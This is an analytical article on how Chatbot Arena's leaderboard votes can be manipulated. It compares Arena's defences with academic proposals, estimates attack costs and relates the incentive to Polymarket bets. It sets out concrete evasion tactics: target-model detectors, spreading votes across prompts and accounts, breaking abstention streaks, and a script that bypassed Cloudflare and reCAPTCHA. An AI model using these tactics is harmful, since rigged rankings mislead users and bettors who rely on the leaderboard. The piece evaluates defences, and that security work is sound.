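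| Defence | Status in January 2025 | Arena's pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare bot protection | In place | No mention |
| Daily limit on votes per IP address | In place | No mention |
| Discarding votes when a model's identity leaks | In place | In use, stronger since July 2025 |
| Discarding votes on heavily repeated prompts | In place | In use, stronger since July 2025 |
| Filtering out voters with unusual patterns | In place | In use, with a filter added in September 2025 |
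| reCAPTCHA | In place or on the way | No mention |
| Login | On the way | No mention |
| Requiring a new prompt every time | Proposal | No mention |
| Adding noise to the published scores | Proposal | No mention |

In July 2025, Arena began using a language model to find prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity. Arena discards those conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes. It also treats the most common 0.5% of prompts as over-represented, up from 0.1% in late 2024. It limits how many votes it keeps on each of these prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently, which barely changed the rankings.

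The September 2025 filter removes votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". It's unclear how this filter relates to the older check for malicious users. Huang and colleagues say that check was in place before their work began, but a version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* that mentions rules from July 2025 still listed "statistical methods" among the defences LMArena planned to add.

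The same version described login as planned and optional. Optional login would hardly hinder an attacker unless votes from logged-out visitors counted for less. Arena's current policy has no security section, and Arena tells visitors in its FAQ that they can submit as many prompts and votes as they like. Arena may still require login or limit votes without announcing it, since an attacker who knew the limit could stay just under it.

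### What an attack costs

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack with a formula:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × price per account + N × price per action + cost of the detector

N is the number of actions (interactions or votes), and m is the most actions one account can take before the platform blocks or detects it. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts.

With no defences, one account is enough and actions are nearly free, so the attacker pays only for the detector. To train it on one prompt, Huang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model, each up to 512 tokens (word fragments) long. They estimate that this cost at most $0.128 per proprietary model and $0.046 per open model. For ten proprietary and twenty open models, the total is about $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for the 200 prompts they used.

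One proposed countermeasure is to reject prompts that someone has already used, or give them less weight, so that attackers have to keep paying for new prompts and detectors. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to fourth took 18,000 interactions. If each needed a new prompt and a new detector, the attack would cost about $39,600, or about $123 for each of the 322 manipulated votes. This is 90 times what it would cost without that requirement. Moving from fifth to first, with 206,000 interactions, would cost about $453,000.

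These figures hold only if the platform counts every prompt, including those that never lead to a vote. If it checked only prompts with votes, the attacker could reuse one prompt until the target model appeared, vote, and then switch to a new prompt. The attack would then need 322 prompts and cost about $710. Even with the false alarms estimated earlier, which bring the total to about 1,150 votes, it would cost about $2,500.

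Arena's actual rule is much weaker than the proposed one because it limits only the most common prompts. An attacker who spread the 322 votes over 200 prompts would cast fewer than two votes per prompt on average. If Arena counts only prompts that led to a vote, the attacker's prompts would be unlikely to rank among the most common.

A more basic objection is that the $39,600 figure assumes a separate detector for every prompt, while Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on new prompts. At the highest price Huang and colleagues assumed, its 100,000 training answers from 25 models would cost about $256, plus a few hours of computing. Covering all 129 models the same way would cost about $1,300, though the classifier would probably be less accurate with so many models to tell apart. The attacker would still need thousands of new prompts, but a language model could write them cheaply.

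Arena also supplies free training data, because it reveals the models' names after each vote. Castle, a security company, used these names in a small informal test and soon noticed differences between Google's and Anthropic's answers to similar prompts.

### Limits on votes and limits on interactions

Since the detector can be cheap, the cost of an attack depends largely on the price and number of accounts. Huang and colleagues think requiring a login is the most effective way to raise the price, because each account would need its own email address, phone number or social media profile. They don't estimate what that would cost. They also suggest setting m near the median number of actions by honest users.

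The 477,322 users in the voting records cast an average of 3.5 votes each, which gives a rough idea of how low a per-account limit might be. With a limit of four interactions per account, 18,000 interactions would take 4,500 accounts, or $4,500 at an assumed price of $1 per account. The limit would also inconvenience many honest visitors.

A limit on votes alone would do much less to stop target-only voting. At four votes per account, a target-only attacker would need 81 accounts to cast 322 votes, while an attacker who voted in all 18,000 battles would again need 4,500. The daily limit that Zhao and colleagues described applied to votes, so it would have hindered omnipresent voting far more than target-only voting. Either kind of attacker could get around a limit per IP address by switching addresses.

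Requiring a CAPTCHA for every interaction would probably add little to the cost, since commercial services solve them in bulk. At an assumed price of $2 per thousand, 18,000 CAPTCHAs would cost $36.

### Detecting dishonest voters

Huang and colleagues also tested a statistical method for finding dishonest voters. The platform uses past votes to estimate how likely an honest voter would be to make each of a user's choices. It multiplies these probabilities to get L, the likelihood of the user's whole voting record, and calculates T = −2 ln L, which is higher for less likely records. It then simulates many honest voters and flags the user if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as high. Even if all real users voted like the simulated ones, the test would flag about 1% of them, or nearly 4,800 of the 477,322 users.

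In simulation, the test could identify attackers who voted for the target model when it appeared and at random otherwise. Attackers who followed the public ranking in the other battles easily avoided detection, because the target model appears in only 1.6% of battles and the rest of their votes look normal. But avoiding detection this way requires voting in every battle, which makes a limit on votes much more effective.

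The formula also has a weakness when the target is a leading model, because it flags votes for being unlikely rather than repetitive. A user who voted only for the top-ranked model and skipped every other battle would pass, since those votes are very likely. A check for repetition would work better here. If all 129 models were equally likely to win a vote, only about one visitor in 16,600 would cast their first three votes for the same model.

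Huang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the published scores to catch attackers who copy the public ranking. An attacker who follows the altered ranking will sometimes vote differently from honest visitors, so the platform can test whether a user's votes fit the altered ranking better than the original. In their simulation, more noise improved detection but moved models further from their true ranks.

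That trade-off would be hard to accept on the current leaderboard. In mid-November 2026, only 23 points separated the top six models, so noise of a few points could reorder them. Publishing the votes would also remove the noise's protection, because anyone could calculate the true scores. LMArena promised in its old policy to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, but Arena now promises only a portion. An attacker could also ignore the published ranking and vote for the better answer whenever the target model was absent.

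Min and colleagues ran the likelihood test against their own attacks. It detected Omni-BT, but the detection rate fell to 20% when the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally. Those normal votes reduced the attacker's gain in rank by less than 15%.

Omni-On was hard to detect even without a disguise, possibly because the target models ranked low. Omni-On votes against whichever model is closer in rating to the target. When both models rank above the target, the closer one is the weaker, so the attacker votes for the stronger model, as most honest visitors would. For a target near the top, the closer model is usually the stronger one, so the attacker would usually vote for the weaker one, which would probably make Omni-On much easier to detect.

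Zhao and colleagues give another reason why honest and dishonest voters are hard to tell apart. They gave four computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to compare answers to open-ended questions, and the students often disagreed. An unusual opinion is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, and an attacker can hide by choosing prompts for which neither answer is clearly better.

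### Suspending voters and discarding votes

Min and colleagues also tested a simpler rule against attackers who abstain unless the target model appears. If a user makes the same choice in 100 battles in a row, with abstaining counted as a choice, the platform discards the user's next 200 votes. In simulation, this rule removed 80% of the gain from target-only voting.

The size of that effect is a little surprising. At a 1.6% appearance rate, an attacker would reach 100 abstentions in a row after about 240 battles on average. If the platform then ignored the next 200, it would discard a bit under half of the attacker's battles. The simulation may have counted the 200 votes in a way that made the suspension longer.

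The rule is easy to avoid. An attacker could break up the runs by casting one random vote every 100 battles, which would add about 180 votes over 18,000 interactions. The attacker could also switch accounts before reaching 100 battles.

Since attackers can use many accounts, Min and colleagues also tried judging each vote separately. Their filter discards a vote if the losing model's chance of winning, calculated from the existing scores, was above a set threshold. The table shows the average number of places gained.

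| Attack | No filter | Discard if the loser's chance was above 90% | Above 80% | Above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only, abstaining otherwise | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Omni-BT | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Omni-On | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Even the filter's strictest setting left more than half of each gain, and it would also discard many honest votes. If one model has a 71% chance of beating another, the filter would remove the 29% of battles that the stronger model loses. The stronger model would then appear to win every time, and the gap between the two models' scores would grow.

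The filter would do even less among the leading models. A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 147 points, but on the mid-November leaderboard the top model had only about a 53% chance of beating the sixth. The filter would therefore keep every vote between any two of the top six. It would be more useful against unlikely results, such as the two GPT-4 losses that decided first place in Jenny Huang's study.

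### Changing the voting rules or the scoring

Fleisig and colleagues recommend verified login and a check for voters whose choices always help the same model. They also suggest preventing visitors from viewing many battles without voting. That restriction would force an attacker who votes only when the target model appears to cast thousands of extra votes and run into any limit on votes. But it might not reduce the target's gain in ranking. In one of Min and colleagues' tests, the target model rose five places whether attackers abstained or voted normally in battles without it.

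None of this would stop someone from choosing prompts that suit the target model and then voting honestly. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts, for example by language, and giving each group equal weight, but they note that an attacker could choose a less obvious category.

Fleisig and colleagues tested one defence, but against an attack that adds models instead of votes. In this attack, a developer raises one model's rank by submitting copies of another model that usually loses to it but does well against its rivals. Ten copies raised one model by 15 places. Giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models reduced the largest gain to eight places, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They haven't tested whether this change protects against manipulated votes.

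### The missing live measurement

All the detection rates and reductions in rank gain above come from simulations. Arena reports what share of votes some of its filters remove, but its policy, FAQ and changelog don't include the share of manipulated votes that the filters catch. A filter could remove 10% of votes and still catch few manipulated ones if most of the removed votes came from people who typed prompts like "hi".

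The closest thing to a live test is still Zhao and colleagues' October 2024 script, which got past both Cloudflare and reCAPTCHA. It showed that the site accepted automated votes at the time, but not whether the platform later removed them before calculating the scores.

### Betting on the leaderboard

People with no connection to an AI company can also profit from changing the ranking. Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, has used the leaderboard to settle bets. Mousterou (2025) described one market where traders bet on which AI model would be top on 31 January 2025. On 3 January, they gave Gemini an 83% chance and ChatGPT 13%. At those odds, a winning bet on ChatGPT would have paid more than seven times the stake.

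A Reddit user claimed to have manipulated Chatbot Arena votes to win bets like these. The post is no longer available, and one commenter wrote that it was removed at the platform's request. Commenters put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000. The poster also suspected companies such as Google of manipulating votes, but a commenter who claimed to work at Google denied it.

According to the commenters, the platform replied that a Python script would not be enough to beat its defences and that attackers might not notice when it filtered out their votes. It also promised to release a test showing that this kind of attack fails. Some commenters were unconvinced and pointed out that the platform hadn't said it blocked this particular attack, even though the post described it in detail.

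No one has verified that the platform counted the votes or that they changed the ranking. Winning the bets wouldn't prove either, since the model might have come first without them. The promised test doesn't appear in Arena's policy, FAQ or changelog.

An attack costs $440 without defences, and the claimed profit is at least 20 times that. The cost rises to $39,600 with a new detector for every prompt, which is more than twice the claimed profit. Defences that only raise the cost could therefore deter some bettors, but a larger betting market would justify a more expensive attack.

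Castle reports that another Polymarket market, for bets on which company has the best AI model, will pay out according to Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. In mid-November, Gemini models held the top two places. Someone betting on another company could have tried to raise the third-placed model, Muse Wonder, by 15 points. By the rule of thumb from the first section, that would have taken about 550 extra wins.

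The manipulated votes would have to count only until the market settled. Castle describes a similar problem on Spotify in June 2026, when a song briefly topped the US chart while people were betting on whether it would reach number one. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but the betting site had already settled the market. There is no public proof that a bettor was behind the streams.
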